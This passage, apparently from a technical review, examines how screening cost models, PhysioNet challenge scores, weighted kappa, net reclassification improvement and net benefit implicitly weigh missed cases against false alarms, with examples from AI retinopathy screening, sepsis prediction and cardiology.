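|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.2% | 90.3% | −5.5 | −1,490 | −40 | −9.8 |
| 93.3% | 87.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 94.4% | 86.3% | 2.9 | 315 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| 95.4% | 83.7% | 8.1 | 606 | 10.5 | −1.9 |
| 96.3% | 80.4% | 14.8 | 839 | 11.0 | −6.2 |

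The best-value threshold yields a small gain of 839 QALYs, an average of a little over one day of healthy life per person screened.

"Most accurate" here seems to mean the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, since that threshold has the highest sum of the 14 thresholds the paper lists. Choosing the highest sum is the same as maximizing Youden's index, which balances the classes by weighting a missed case 12.4 times as heavily as a false alarm at this prevalence. The comparison therefore starts from a threshold that already includes this weight. The threshold in the first row of the table has higher ordinary accuracy, classifying 90.1% of people correctly against 88.1%.

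The ratio can be worked out from the published totals. Each percentage point of sensitivity adds about 290 QALYs over the 30 years, and each point of specificity lost adds about $2 million in costs. Finding more cases adds almost nothing to the total cost, presumably because the savings from preventing blindness offset the cost of treatment. The willingness to pay for a QALY therefore largely determines how much specificity is worth giving up.

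| Value of a QALY | Points of specificity worth giving up for one point of sensitivity | R in the first year of screening | Best threshold (sensitivity / specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,828 | 4.4 | about 55 | 96.3% / 80.4% |
| $10,276 | 1.4 | about 18 | 94.4% / 86.3% |
| about $8,000 | 1.1 | about 14 | 93.3% / 87.7% |

These ratios use the prevalence in the first year. In the model's later years, cases are probably more common among the people still being screened, so the ratio of 55 would fall to perhaps 30.

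Several thresholds give nearly the same net benefit. A threshold with 95.4% sensitivity has a net benefit only $0.5 million below the best and produces about 7,700 fewer false alarms in the first year alone. When Wang and colleagues varied the model's inputs at random, the best-value threshold ranked first in only 55% of runs. A programme short of eye specialists would have good reason to choose the slightly lower sensitivity.

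The paper also proposes minimum standards of 88.2% sensitivity and 80.4% specificity, but it takes them from thresholds at opposite ends of its list. Software that only just met both would cost about $14 million more and yield over 1,400 fewer QALYs than the most accurate threshold. The 88.2% comes from one of six thresholds that the paper recommends as "cost-saving". All six have a negative net benefit, because each saves at most $7,377 for each QALY lost, and the paper values a QALY at $30,828.

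Without an economic model, developers often set a high sensitivity target. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) tested Korean software with thresholds set for 99% sensitivity because missed cases are "generally regarded as more consequential". On the Chinese curve, the highest sensitivity was 99.4%, with a specificity of 31.9%. Moving from the best-value threshold to that point adds about 195 false alarms for each extra case found. The Korean software may have a better curve, but its developers would still need a ratio for weighing missed cases against false alarms to know whether 99% was too high.

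### Judgements inside the model

The price of a QALY is the most visible judgement in the model. Wang and colleagues set it at $37,259 in cities and $25,751 in the countryside. The best threshold for cities has a sensitivity of 96.9%, and the best for rural areas has a sensitivity of 94.7%. Part of that gap comes from prevalence, which was 8.1% in cities and 5.4% in rural areas, but part comes from valuing a year of healthy life 45% more in a city, which a health ministry might not want to defend.

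The model includes the financial cost of a false alarm, such as the examination, travel and lost income of the patient or a relative. It seems to include no loss of health, because the QALYs rise with sensitivity at the same rate however far specificity falls. The best-value threshold produces about 17,000 more false alarms than the most accurate one in the first year. If the patient lost about eight days of healthy life to each of those, the whole net benefit of $11 million would disappear. If false alarms in later years are counted too, a loss of a day or two each would probably be enough. A few weeks of worry about going blind could plausibly be equivalent to that loss.

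The utilities come from earlier studies, which disagree. For people with no retinopathy, Wang and colleagues found published values of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.94. One of their sources is a survey of people with diabetes in Kinmen, Taiwan, so the computed weight depends partly on questionnaire answers, as do the severity scores for tuberculosis drugs. The harm of a missed case depends on the gaps between the utilities for different states, so a spread of 0.10 in one utility matters.

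The researchers also had to choose how fast the disease progresses. They assumed that 7% of people without referable retinopathy develop it each year, which looks too high when only 7.4% of those screened already had it. They derived the figure from two sets of published rates, one for developing mild changes and one for progressing from mild changes to referable disease. Five in six people without referable disease had no changes. If only the one in six with mild changes can progress to referable disease within a year, the published rates imply an annual figure of 0.4% to 2.8%. A lower figure would leave fewer cases to find and would favour a threshold with higher specificity. The researchers varied this input by only 10% either way and reported that the ranking barely changed.

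The model also discounts future costs by 3% a year and future QALYs by 3.5%. A year of sight saved 15 years from now therefore counts for about 60% of one saved today, while a needless referral this year counts in full. Researchers can also leave out later years altogether. *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann, 2026) covers only five years for American health systems, which excludes most of the blindness that a missed case might cause later.

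### Attendance at follow-up

Flagging people helps only those who go to the appointment. Wang and colleagues assumed that 50% would attend and that 70% of those diagnosed would accept treatment. In one rural region, 33% had attended. Attendance probably has little effect on the choice of threshold, because someone who doesn't attend gets no treatment but also adds no examination costs. It has a much larger effect on whether to screen at all, because the programme pays for the photographs whether or not anyone attends.

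Shi, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-utility analysis of deep learning-based opportunistic osteoporosis screening using chest radiographs*, show how large this second effect can be. They modelled software that looks for osteoporosis, or fragile bones, in X-rays that Taiwanese women have had for other reasons. If every flagged woman had a bone scan and every woman diagnosed took the drugs, screening cost $21,827 per QALY, well below the willingness-to-pay threshold of $39,492. In a trial of the software, only 14.6% of flagged women had the scan. At that rate, screening cost $45,691 per QALY, which is above the threshold, even if every woman diagnosed took the drugs.

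The same study compared 371 thresholds. Per 1,000 women, the most cost-effective one missed 48 cases, compared with 26 at the developers' default, and raised about 52 fewer false alarms. In the model, a missed case therefore counts for less than about 2.3 false alarms, probably because each woman diagnosed needs years of drug treatment. But the net benefit of the two thresholds differs by only about 1%. Shi and colleagues advise clinics to consider how many missed cases are acceptable as well as cost-effectiveness. The model is supposed to count the harm of missed cases already, so this advice makes sense only if the model left something out.

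People may also respond differently to software than to a human grader. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that people who had AI-supported retinopathy screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up as a comparison group. An attendance rate measured in a programme with human graders may therefore be wrong for one that uses AI.

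### What reviewers and the UK committee ask for

Many screening models leave out the consequences of wrong results. *Assessing the value of screening tools* (Iragorri and Spackman, 2018) reviewed 68 economic evaluations from 2017, and only 22 included the costs and outcomes of people who received a wrong result. Ten assumed that everyone complied with screening, and 15 did not model treatment. One of those 15 was a British study of automated retinopathy grading. It measured the cost per appropriate screening outcome, so it could not show how a missed case affects a patient's sight. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2025) found 18 evaluations of AI screening that used different methods and inputs, and listed the trade-off between accuracy and cost-effectiveness among the main issues.

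*Ten recommendations for modelling cost effectiveness of screening* (Mandrik, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), written by an international group of experts, recommends that modellers include false alarms where possible, because leaving them out understates both costs and harms. Modellers may leave out missed cases only when comparing screening with no screening, and only if a wrong result does not change when the person is diagnosed or what happens to them. They should also define both errors, because "false positive" can mean either a needless recall or a wrong final diagnosis, which is rarer and much more harmful.

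The experts also want modellers to allow for people who skip follow-up, and to check whether clinics can handle the extra referrals. For lack of evidence, they left open how to discount future benefits and how much to pay for a QALY. In the Chinese study, changing the amount paid for a QALY alone moved the ratio from 18 to 55.

The UK National Screening Committee recommends which screening programmes to run. According to its guidance, UK NSC (2022), it requests models case by case, mainly where no study has measured the benefits, harms and costs directly. A model should weigh the benefits of screening against its harms and costs, and show where the evidence is weakest. Clinicians, programme managers and members of the public help to choose the model's structure and inputs and check its results. The guidance does not set a ratio for weighing missed cases against false alarms, or a price for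 a QALY.

The committee also uses models before anyone has tested a new screening method. For a prenatal blood test for sickle cell disease and thalassaemia, it asked for a model of how different levels of accuracy would affect outcomes and costs. It wanted to use the results to set the minimum sensitivity and specificity, and then to work out how large a study would be needed to test them. This approach bases minimum standards on outcomes and costs, which the tuberculosis targets did only in part.

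The UK does not yet have the economic evidence on automated grading for retinopathy. In May, UK NSC (2026) reported that it did not recommend automated grading, and it opened a consultation that ran until August. Its new evidence review concluded that some products are as good as the first human grader and could be tested in the health service. Most products matched human graders at finding severe disease but were worse at recognising healthy eyes. The review found no new British studies of value for money.

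The Chinese ratio would not fill that gap. In the British programme, a second human grader checks any photograph that the first considers abnormal or hard to read. If software replaced the first grader, a false alarm would usually take a few minutes of the second grader's time rather than lead to a hospital visit. The ratio could therefore be much higher, and the best threshold lower.

### Squared distances in retinopathy grading

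Software often sorts photographs into several grades instead of giving a yes or no answer. The Chinese programme used five, from no retinopathy (R0) through background changes (R1) and pre-proliferative disease (R2) to two grades of proliferative disease (R3s and R3a). It referred people from R2 upwards. Researchers commonly score this kind of grading with weighted kappa, which measures agreement between two graders:

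weighted kappa = 1 − (penalty for the observed disagreements ÷ penalty expected by chance).

With quadratic weights, the penalty for each disagreement is the square of the number of grades between the two answers. The penalty is 1 for an error of one grade, 4 for two grades, 9 for three and 16 for four.

*Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced the measure for nominal scales, whose categories, such as psychiatric diagnoses, have no built-in order. Such categories have no distances to square, so the weights had to come from judgements of how serious each disagreement was. Cohen also allowed the two directions of an error to have different weights. Squared distance later became the usual choice for ordered grades, probably partly because weighted kappa then equals the ordinary correlation coefficient when the two graders use each grade as often as each other.

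Squared distance doesn't penalize screening errors according to their consequences. Suppose one program grades 40 people with R2 as R1, and another grades 10 people with R3a as R2. Each has a total penalty of 40, so their scores differ only slightly, because of the chance term. But the first program sends home 40 people who need a specialist, while the second refers all 10, though perhaps less urgently than it should. Quadratic weights also give the same penalty to grading R1 as R2, a needless referral, and grading R2 as R1, a missed case.

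A programme could instead choose its own weights, as Cohen intended. It could heavily penalise errors that cross the line between R1 and R2, with a larger penalty for a missed case than for a needless referral. To set those two penalties, it would need a cost ratio.

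## Sepsis and heart disease: scoring rules written for competitions

The organisers of a prediction competition have to decide in advance how heavily to weight a missed case against a false alarm, because they need a formula to pick the winner. A screening programme can run for years without stating that weight.

The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenges are yearly contests on medical data. Teams submit software, and the organisers run it on patient records the teams have never seen. Since 2019 the organisers have written several scoring rules meant to reflect the consequences of errors for patients and clinics.

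### The sepsis score, hour by hour

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Delays in treatment are dangerous, so the goal of the 2019 contest was early warning. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019) describe the contest in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*. They published the intensive-care records of 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems, A and B, and held back those of another 24,819 patients from A, B and a third system, C. An algorithm had to decide whether to flag the patient for every hour of every stay.

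If the patient never develops sepsis, each flagged hour subtracts 0.05 points and each unflagged hour scores zero. If the patient does develop it, the reward for a flag rises from 0 twelve hours before onset to 1 six hours before, then falls back to 0 three hours after. A flag more than twelve hours before onset subtracts 0.05 points, like any false alarm. Leaving the patient unflagged carries no penalty until six hours before onset. The penalty then grows every hour and reaches 2 points three hours after onset.

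| Time relative to onset | Points if flagged | Points if not flagged | Gain from flagging | Gain ÷ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| 9 hours before | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 6 hours before | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 3 hours before | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 27 |
| Onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 | 33 |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 40 |

The last column is the cost ratio for that hour. *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, 2019), by the team that came sixth, gives the same ratio of 33 for the hour of onset. It also proves that maximising the score is the same as minimising a count of wrongly classified hours, each weighted by the gain from flagging.

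The reward for a flag peaks six hours before onset. After that, the penalty for not flagging grows faster than the reward shrinks, so the gain from flagging keeps growing. Over a whole stay, an algorithm can gain at most 17.5 points on a patient with sepsis. Only 3.5 of those points come from flags at least six hours before onset, which is what the organisers asked for, and 7.3 come from flags at or after onset.

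The late flags may be of little use to doctors. The organisers dated the onset of sepsis from either a measured decline in organ function or the doctors' order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, whichever came first. When the order came first, a flag at onset or later adds nothing to what the doctors already suspect.

### One patient's score

The table gives the points for five ways of flagging a patient whose sepsis begins in hour 48 and whose record ends in hour 51.

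| Hours flagged | Points | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 24 (too early), then 40 to 51 | 6.25 | 0.93 |
| 1 to 51 | 5.75 | 0.90 |
| 48 to 51 | −2.67 | 0.42 |
| 42 only | −9.00 | 0.06 |
| None | −10.00 | 0 |

The first row has five needless hours at −0.05 each, 2.5 points for hours 40 to 42, and 4 points for the rest. The normalised score is

(points − points for never flagging) ÷ (best possible points − points for never flagging),

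so the best possible algorithm scores 1 and one that never flags anyone scores 0. Here the best possible total is 7.5, and the first row works out as 16.25 ÷ 17.5. The organisers apply this formula to the total over all patients, not to each patient separately.

A single alert at the ideal moment earns 6% of the available points, because the score counts each hour and the algorithm gives no alert for the next nine. Flagging the patient from the first hour of the stay earns 90%. A nurse would probably prefer the single alert.

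The hourly points also imply a ratio between missed cases and false alarms for whole patients. The average stay in hospital A was 36 hours, so an algorithm that flags a patient without sepsis for an entire stay loses about 1.8 points. If it never flags a patient with sepsis, it loses 17.5 points, nearly ten times as many. This ratio corresponds to flagging patients whose risk of sepsis is above about 9%. In hospital A, 8.8% of patients developed sepsis, and in hospital B 5.7% did. Flagging every patient at every hour would therefore score roughly −0.1 in A and −0.7 in B, so never flagging is the harder baseline to beat.

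### Where the numbers came from

The organisers write that they chose the values "to reflect the broad clinical realities of sepsis detection and treatment". They cite research on septic shock in which each hour of delay raised mortality by 3.6% to 9.9%, and they list alarm fatigue, overuse of antibiotics and wasted attention as harms of false alarms. These are good reasons to penalise a miss more than a false alarm and to increase the penalty for a miss over time, but they don't explain why the penalty for a miss should be 2 rather than 5, or the penalty for a false alarm 0.05 rather than 0.2.

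The paper reports no panel, no calculation from outcome data and no test of other values, so the weights are its authors' own choices. Two of the eight authors list a medical degree. One entrant's paper, *Early Sepsis Prediction with Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, calls the score "designed by physicians", which suggests more clinical backing than the organisers claimed. The organisers said any hospital could substitute its own values and time points.

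### The hospital nobody had seen

The contest drew 853 entries from 104 teams, and the organisers were able to score the final algorithms of 88 teams. These are the official top five.

| Rank | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| 4 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
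| 5 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |

The teams had training data from A and B but none from C. In C, all five did worse than an algorithm that never flags anyone. But the combined score in the last column makes the winner look useful everywhere.

The teams' ranking by score in A also had almost no relation to their ranking in C. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.03. For AUC it was 0.94, so the algorithms that ranked patients best in A generally did so in C too. Within C, teams' AUCs were almost unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.05).

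The most likely explanation is that teams had tuned their cut-offs to A and B, which affects the score but not AUC. Resetting the cut-off on C's own records would have prevented a score below zero, because flagging nobody scores zero. The score did expose this problem, which the organisers count in its favour, but any measure that keeps the cut-off fixed would have done the same, however it weighted the errors.

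### Partial credit for heart diagnoses

In the 2020 contest, teams had to look for 27 diagnoses instead of one in electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues argue in *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* that some misdiagnoses do more harm than others and that AUC cannot reflect this. Their cardiologists filled in a table that gives full credit for the right diagnosis and partial credit for a wrong one that would lead to similar treatment or carry similar risks. The two diagnoses in each of three near-identical pairs count as the same.

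The score then divides the credit for each recording by the number of distinct diagnoses in the true list and the algorithm's list combined. Suppose a patient has atrial fibrillation, and the table gives half credit for confusing it with atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder.

- An algorithm that names only fibrillation gets 1.
- One that names only flutter gets 0.25, because two diagnoses are now in play and the half credit is divided by two.
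- One that names both gets 0.75, half a point for the right answer and a quarter for the wrong one.

An algorithm that rates the two diagnoses equally likely scores 0.625 on average if it guesses one and 0.75 if it names both. With these numbers, it should name both unless it gives one of them a probability above two-thirds.

The cardiologists decided which confusions to forgive, but they did not choose R, the ratio of the penalty for a missed diagnosis to the penalty for a wrongly added one. The division also fixes that ratio. Ignoring partial credit, if a patient has two true diagnoses, missing one loses half a point and adding a wrong one to the correct pair loses a third, so R is 1.5. R is highest, at 2, for a patient with one true diagnosis, and falls towards 1 as the number of diagnoses grows.

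According to PhysioNet's *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* (2020), an algorithm that always answers "normal" scores 0, and one that returns every diagnosis for everyone should score below 0. The organisers published the formula, but their description omits how many cardiologists took part, whether they disagreed and how they reached agreement. The cardiologists' judgement has more clinical standing than the sepsis values, but it falls well short of structured elicitation. In *Announcing the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2021*, the organisers set the same task with as few as two of the usual twelve leads, which are electrical views of the heart. The 2021 contest used the same score.

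### Heart murmurs and the price of an expert

The 2022 contest used recordings of heart sounds. Teams had to detect murmurs, which the organisers scored by weighted accuracy, and predict whether the patient's clinical outcome was normal or abnormal, which they scored by cost. According to *From theoretical models to practical deployment*, a study by one of the teams, that cost includes an expert's review of each patient the algorithm flags, adjusted for the experts' capacity, as well as treatment and the much higher cost of leaving an abnormal patient untreated.

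This kind of cost function gives a ratio once the amounts are filled in. Suppose that a missed patient costs 1,000 units, treatment 200 and an expert review 10. Finding the patient costs 210, so the harm of a miss is 790, the harm of a false alarm is 10, and their ratio, R, is 79. If the experts are so busy that one more review costs 40, R falls to 19 and the decision threshold rises from 1.3% to 5%, although the disease is no less dangerous. A clinic with one cardiologist should therefore use a different cut-off from a clinic with ten, which a fixed ratio does not allow.

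### A limit on tests instead of a weight

Chagas disease is a parasitic infection, spread mostly by insects in Central and South America, that can damage the heart years later. A blood test confirms it, but many places have few tests. Entrants in the 2025 contest, described in *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025), wrote algorithms that rank people by risk from their ECGs. An algorithm's score is the share of all infected people it places in the top 5% of its ranking. The 5% is the organisers' estimate of testing capacity in much of Brazil.

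This rule contains no cost ratio and does not need one to rank the entries. Suppose a clinic has M tests for a population with P infected people, and an algorithm's list finds T of them. The other M − T tests are false alarms, and the clinic misses P − T people. The total cost is

(M − T) + R × (P − T) = M + R × P − (1 + R) × T.

M, R and P are the same for every algorithm, so the one with the highest T has the lowest cost whatever R is. Because the number of tests is fixed, each extra case found also removes one false alarm, so there is no trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

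The 5% limit on testing now sets the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The dataset closest to a national screening campaign, ELSA-Brasil, consisted largely of people without symptoms, and 2.04% of participants were infected. The winning algorithm scored 0.125 on it. At that score, testing 500 of 10,000 people would find about 26 of the 204 infections and miss 178, with 19 false alarms for each case found. Testing the other 9,500 people as well would add about 52 false alarms for each further case found.

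A needless blood test does little harm, but a missed infection can lead to heart failure. If a missed infection is more than 52 times as bad as a needless test, the best policy, considering only those harms, is to test everyone, and the money might be better spent on tests than on algorithms. The score cannot show this because it assumes that tests are scarce.

A capacity limit has an advantage over a chosen weight because a health ministry can count its tests but cannot look up the harm of a missed case. However, the organisers give no source for their 5% limit, and they note that capacity varies by place and over time. Two algorithms could also change rank at a limit of 2% or 20%, just as two screens can when R changes.

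Scores also depended heavily on the dataset.

| Test dataset | Median team | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| REDS-II | 0.275 | 0.468 |
| SaMi-Trop 3 | 0.236 | 0.376 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 0.100 | 0.125 |

Testing people at random would score 0.05. REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 included many patients with symptoms, whose ECGs are easier to recognise. Their scores are also based on fewer healthy people than they seem to be. Half of the 560 REDS-II test recordings came from infected patients, and the organisers made about 48 slightly altered versions of each of the others to bring prevalence down to about 2%. One healthy recording that looks infected could therefore take up to 48 of the 686 places on the list.

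### Class balancing by age

The 2026 contest returned to using a weight, this time a statistical one. Teams had to predict from overnight sleep recordings who would be diagnosed with cognitive impairment within one to six years. The early phase was scored by AUC, as the organisers confirmed to an entrant in *Scoring metrics for this year's challenge* (2026). In June, after feedback, they announced in *Launching the official phase of the PhysioNet Challenge 2026* new measures that take age into account.

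PhysioNet's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies* gives the scoring rule for one competition. With p as the prevalence among people of about the patient's age, a true positive earns 1 ÷ p − 1 points, a true negative earns 1 ÷ (1 − p) − 1, and either error loses 1. Compared with the correct answer, a miss therefore lowers the score by 1 ÷ p and a false alarm by 1 ÷ (1 − p). Their ratio, R, is (1 − p) ÷ p, which is the class-balancing weight for each age. If 2% of 55-year-olds and 20% of 80-year-olds are later diagnosed, a missed case counts as much as 49 false alarms in the younger group and 4 in the older one.

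The organisers wanted to reward algorithms for finding impairment in younger patients. A doctor might agree that missing a case at 55 is worse than missing one in an older patient, because the younger patient has more years left to live, but prevalence does not measure those years.

The rule is easier to justify as a test of what the sleep recording adds. At every age, flagging everyone and flagging no one both average exactly zero points, so an algorithm that uses only age and flags everyone over 75 also scores about zero. That is sensible for a contest about sleep recordings, but a clinic that took its threshold from the same rule would flag anyone with an above-average risk for their age, whether or not an early diagnosis would help them.

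### What became of the sepsis score

Reyna and colleagues suggested in 2019 that their score be considered for wider use in clinical care. They argued that accuracy and F-measures treat prediction as a single decision, and that AUC involves no decision. The fact that all the teams used the score does not show that they agreed with its values, since no team could win without optimising it.

Outside the contest, researchers have used the score mainly to compare their own models with the entrants'. *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* reports a score of up to 0.89 for its model on records from hospitals A and B, about twice what the best entrants got on the hidden records from those hospitals. It also reports, as a caution, that one team fell from 0.522 on the public data to 0.364 in the third hospital. But 0.364 was the team's score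 across all three hospitals. In the third hospital alone the team scored −0.048, so the warning should have been much stronger.

Given those negative scores, *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) is right to cite the contest as an example of research in which sophisticated models needed tougher baselines, and to accept the organisers' view that standard measures had failed to capture clinical usefulness.

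The 2019 sepsis data have probably lasted better than the sepsis score. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness*, published in 2026, reuses the records but reports its models' performance as ROC curves, the kind of measure the organisers had hoped to improve on. The ECG score has lasted somewhat better. *ECG-Mamba* reports it alongside AUC and presents it as a measure that reflects cardiologists' priorities. No single measure seems to have replaced the sepsis score, and the organisers wrote different rules for their later contests.

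Hammoud and colleagues, who entered the contest, evaluated their own algorithm as a ward would use it, counting a patient as flagged from the first alert. At the cut-off with the highest score, it flagged 45% of the patients who never developed sepsis. For patients who did, the median first alert came 27 hours before onset, far too early by the contest's standard. They blame the scoring weights, because a small improvement at the hour of onset can offset the penalties for many alarms long before it.

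The scoring rule penalises early alerts only lightly. An alert that starts 27 hours early and never stops wastes 15 hours, which loses 0.75 of a possible 17.5 points. Early alerts also occur because many patients already look very ill well before onset. Of 407 patients with a long enough record, 283 had a higher predicted risk 15 hours before onset than at onset, so the algorithm was mostly recognising who was very ill, not when sepsis was about to start.

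Ward staff would care more about what share of flagged patients have sepsis. About 7% of the patients in the public records had it. Even if the algorithm had caught all of them, at most 15% of the patients it flagged would have had sepsis, or nearly six false alarms for each case. Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, name frequent false alarms as a central reason such algorithms have not reached routine care. Clinicians who hear too many false alarms respond less readily to all alarms, which delays treatment.

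The 2019 score cannot account for this effect. It subtracts 0.05 for every hour flagged needlessly, whether it is the first of the day or the five-hundredth, and gives full credit for a correct flag even if the staff have stopped responding. A hospital could raise this penalty, but it would first have to measure how its staff react to alerts, which it cannot do from records of past patients.

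## Net reclassification improvement and net benefit: how one lost standing and the other gained it

Most of the PhysioNet scoring rules were used only in their contests, but two general measures from the 2000s spread much further. Net reclassification improvement, introduced in 2008, appeared in hundreds of papers within five years and then lost the support of many statisticians. Net benefit, introduced in 2006, is now part of the standard advice on evaluating prediction models. Researchers use both to decide whether a new model is better than an old one, but they set the ratio between missed cases and false alarms in very different ways.

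### A marker that barely moves the AUC

Heart disease researchers often want to know whether a new blood test or scan adds anything to a model that already uses age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. They used to compare the AUCs of the two models, but the AUC hardly changes once the basic model is fairly good. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2008) proposed the net reclassification improvement (NRI) in response to calls for a more sensitive measure.

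The method starts with risk categories that guide treatment, such as a ten-year risk below 6%, from 6% to 20%, and above 20%. The old and new models each put every person in a category. Moving up is an improvement for someone who later develops the disease and a mistake for someone who does not. The index is

NRI = (share of cases moving up − share moving down) + (share of non-cases moving down − share moving up).

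Pencina and colleagues tried the NRI on HDL cholesterol in 3,264 people, 183 of whom developed coronary heart disease over ten years. Adding HDL to the model moved 29 of these 183 to a higher risk category and 7 to a lower one, a net gain of 22 people, or 0.120. Among the other 3,081, it moved 174 down and 173 up, which added almost nothing. The NRI was 0.121 and highly significant, while the AUC rose only from 0.762 to 0.774 (p = 0.092).

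Adding HDL also improves the model's net benefit. The model with HDL finds 11 more cases at both the 6% and 20% thresholds, with 7 fewer false alarms at 6% and 5 more at 20%. These gains are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same people.

The size of the NRI is harder to interpret. With a single cut-off at either 6% or 20%, the NRI for HDL would have been about 0.06, so about half of the 0.121 comes from using both cut-offs. Pencina and colleagues warned that the result depended on somewhat arbitrary categories, and said that the AUC should remain the first criterion.

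### The ratio inside the index

With two risk categories, high and low, a case who moves up becomes a true positive and a non-case who moves up becomes a false alarm. Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, point out that the two halves of the NRI are then the changes in sensitivity and specificity. Their sum is the change in Youden's index, so the two-category NRI weights missed cases against false alarms by the class-balancing ratio, the number of non-cases per case. At 1% prevalence, one missed case counts as much as 99 false alarms, whatever the disease and the treatment.

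The cut-off between the categories already implies a different ratio. Kerr and colleagues give an example in which researchers added a scan of calcium in the heart's arteries to a model for 5,878 people, 209 of whom had a coronary event. With a 10% threshold for high risk, the model with the scan found 40 more cases and raised 156 more false alarms. The table converts the extra false alarms into the equivalent number of cases at three ratios.

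| Source of the ratio | R | Net gain from the scan, in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two-category NRI | 27 | +34 |
| The 10% threshold | 9 | +23 |
| Counting all errors equally | 1 | −116 |

The NRI of 0.164 is the first row's value divided by the 209 cases. The second row applies to a doctor who treats at 10%, and there the scan still helps, but by a third less. Kerr and colleagues use the third row to argue that the positive NRI hides a worse result for the population as a whole. Their argument holds only if missing a coronary event is no worse than a false alarm, a weighting they don't recommend either.

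Other researchers did recommend an "absolute NRI", which gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. Leening and Pencina (2018), in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, replied that equal weights make sense only for a treatment threshold of 50%. They argued that the original index "naturally weights" people with and without the event by how rare the event is. But that weighting is right only when the treatment threshold equals the event rate. The 7.5% threshold in American cholesterol guidelines, their own example, implies that a missed case counts 12.3 times as much as a false alarm in every population, while the ratio in the NRI changes with the event rate.

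### Quick adoption and useless markers

The index spread fast. *Reporting standards are needed for evaluations of risk reclassification* (2011) mentions a review that found 51 papers using the technique within three years. By 2013, Kerr and colleagues counted about 800 papers that cited the original article and contained the abbreviation. They also found that users often described the NRI as the proportion of patients whom the new model classified better, although it is not a proportion and can be as high as 2.

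In 2011 Pencina and colleagues introduced a version without categories, in which any rise in a case's predicted risk counts as an improvement, however small. Kerr and colleagues describe a marker that scores 0.622 on this version whether the old model is useless (an AUC of 0.5) or nearly perfect (0.99), although it adds far less to the nearly perfect model. In the calcium data, more than half of the people without an event had a new risk within one percentage point of the old one. The category-free index counts all of these changes, though they would rarely affect treatment.

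The most damaging finding was that the NRI was likely to be positive even for a marker that carries no information. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013) showed this in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* by fitting models on one group of people and testing them on a large separate group, which normally protects against flattering results. In *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, Hilden and Gerds had identified the underlying fault, which is that the NRI is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, no set of predictions scores better on average than the true risks. Under the NRI, a poorly calibrated model can beat a model that gives everyone their true risk.

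Suppose 5% of a hypothetical population of 10,000 have a disease, treatment starts at a 20% risk (R = 4), and the old model is perfectly calibrated with an AUC of 0.86. The new model adds a marker with no predictive value and, because of a fitting error, doubles everyone's predicted odds of disease.

| | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 193 | 350 | 0.0106 |
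| New model, odds doubled | 284 | 877 | 0.0065 |

The NRI is +0.127, slightly higher than for HDL cholesterol, yet the new model ranks people exactly as before. It flags people whose true risk is above 11% instead of 20%, which adds 5.8 false alarms for each extra case it catches. That is too many if a missed case counts as much as 4 false alarms, but seems acceptable if it counts as much as 19, the class-balancing ratio. Net benefit falls by more than a third. Pepe and colleagues note that miscalibration alone cannot make net benefit, the Brier score or measures based on the ROC curve large.

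The formula for the significance test also treats the fitted model as exactly known, so the confidence intervals are usually too narrow. For the cases in the calcium study, the formula gives an interval from 0.125 to 0.258. Bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data, gives 0.097 to 0.286.

### The defence and the weighted version

A reply to Hilden and Gerds in the same journal, *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models* (2014), made calibration a condition of using the index. That would fix the invented example, since recalibrating the new model would reduce its NRI to zero. But researchers then have to separate the effect of a new marker from the effect of recalibration, as *Development and validation of two SCORE-based cardiovascular risk prediction models* did for heart disease in Eastern Europe.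 Its new model had an NRI of 0.14 in the validation data. Recalibrating the old model alone gave 0.09, and seven new risk factors added 0.06.

Pencina and colleagues had already addressed the ratio in 2011 with a weighted NRI, which requires the user to specify the benefit of flagging someone who will have an event and the benefit of not flagging someone who will not. Kerr and colleagues prove that, with two categories, the weighted NRI equals the change in net benefit.

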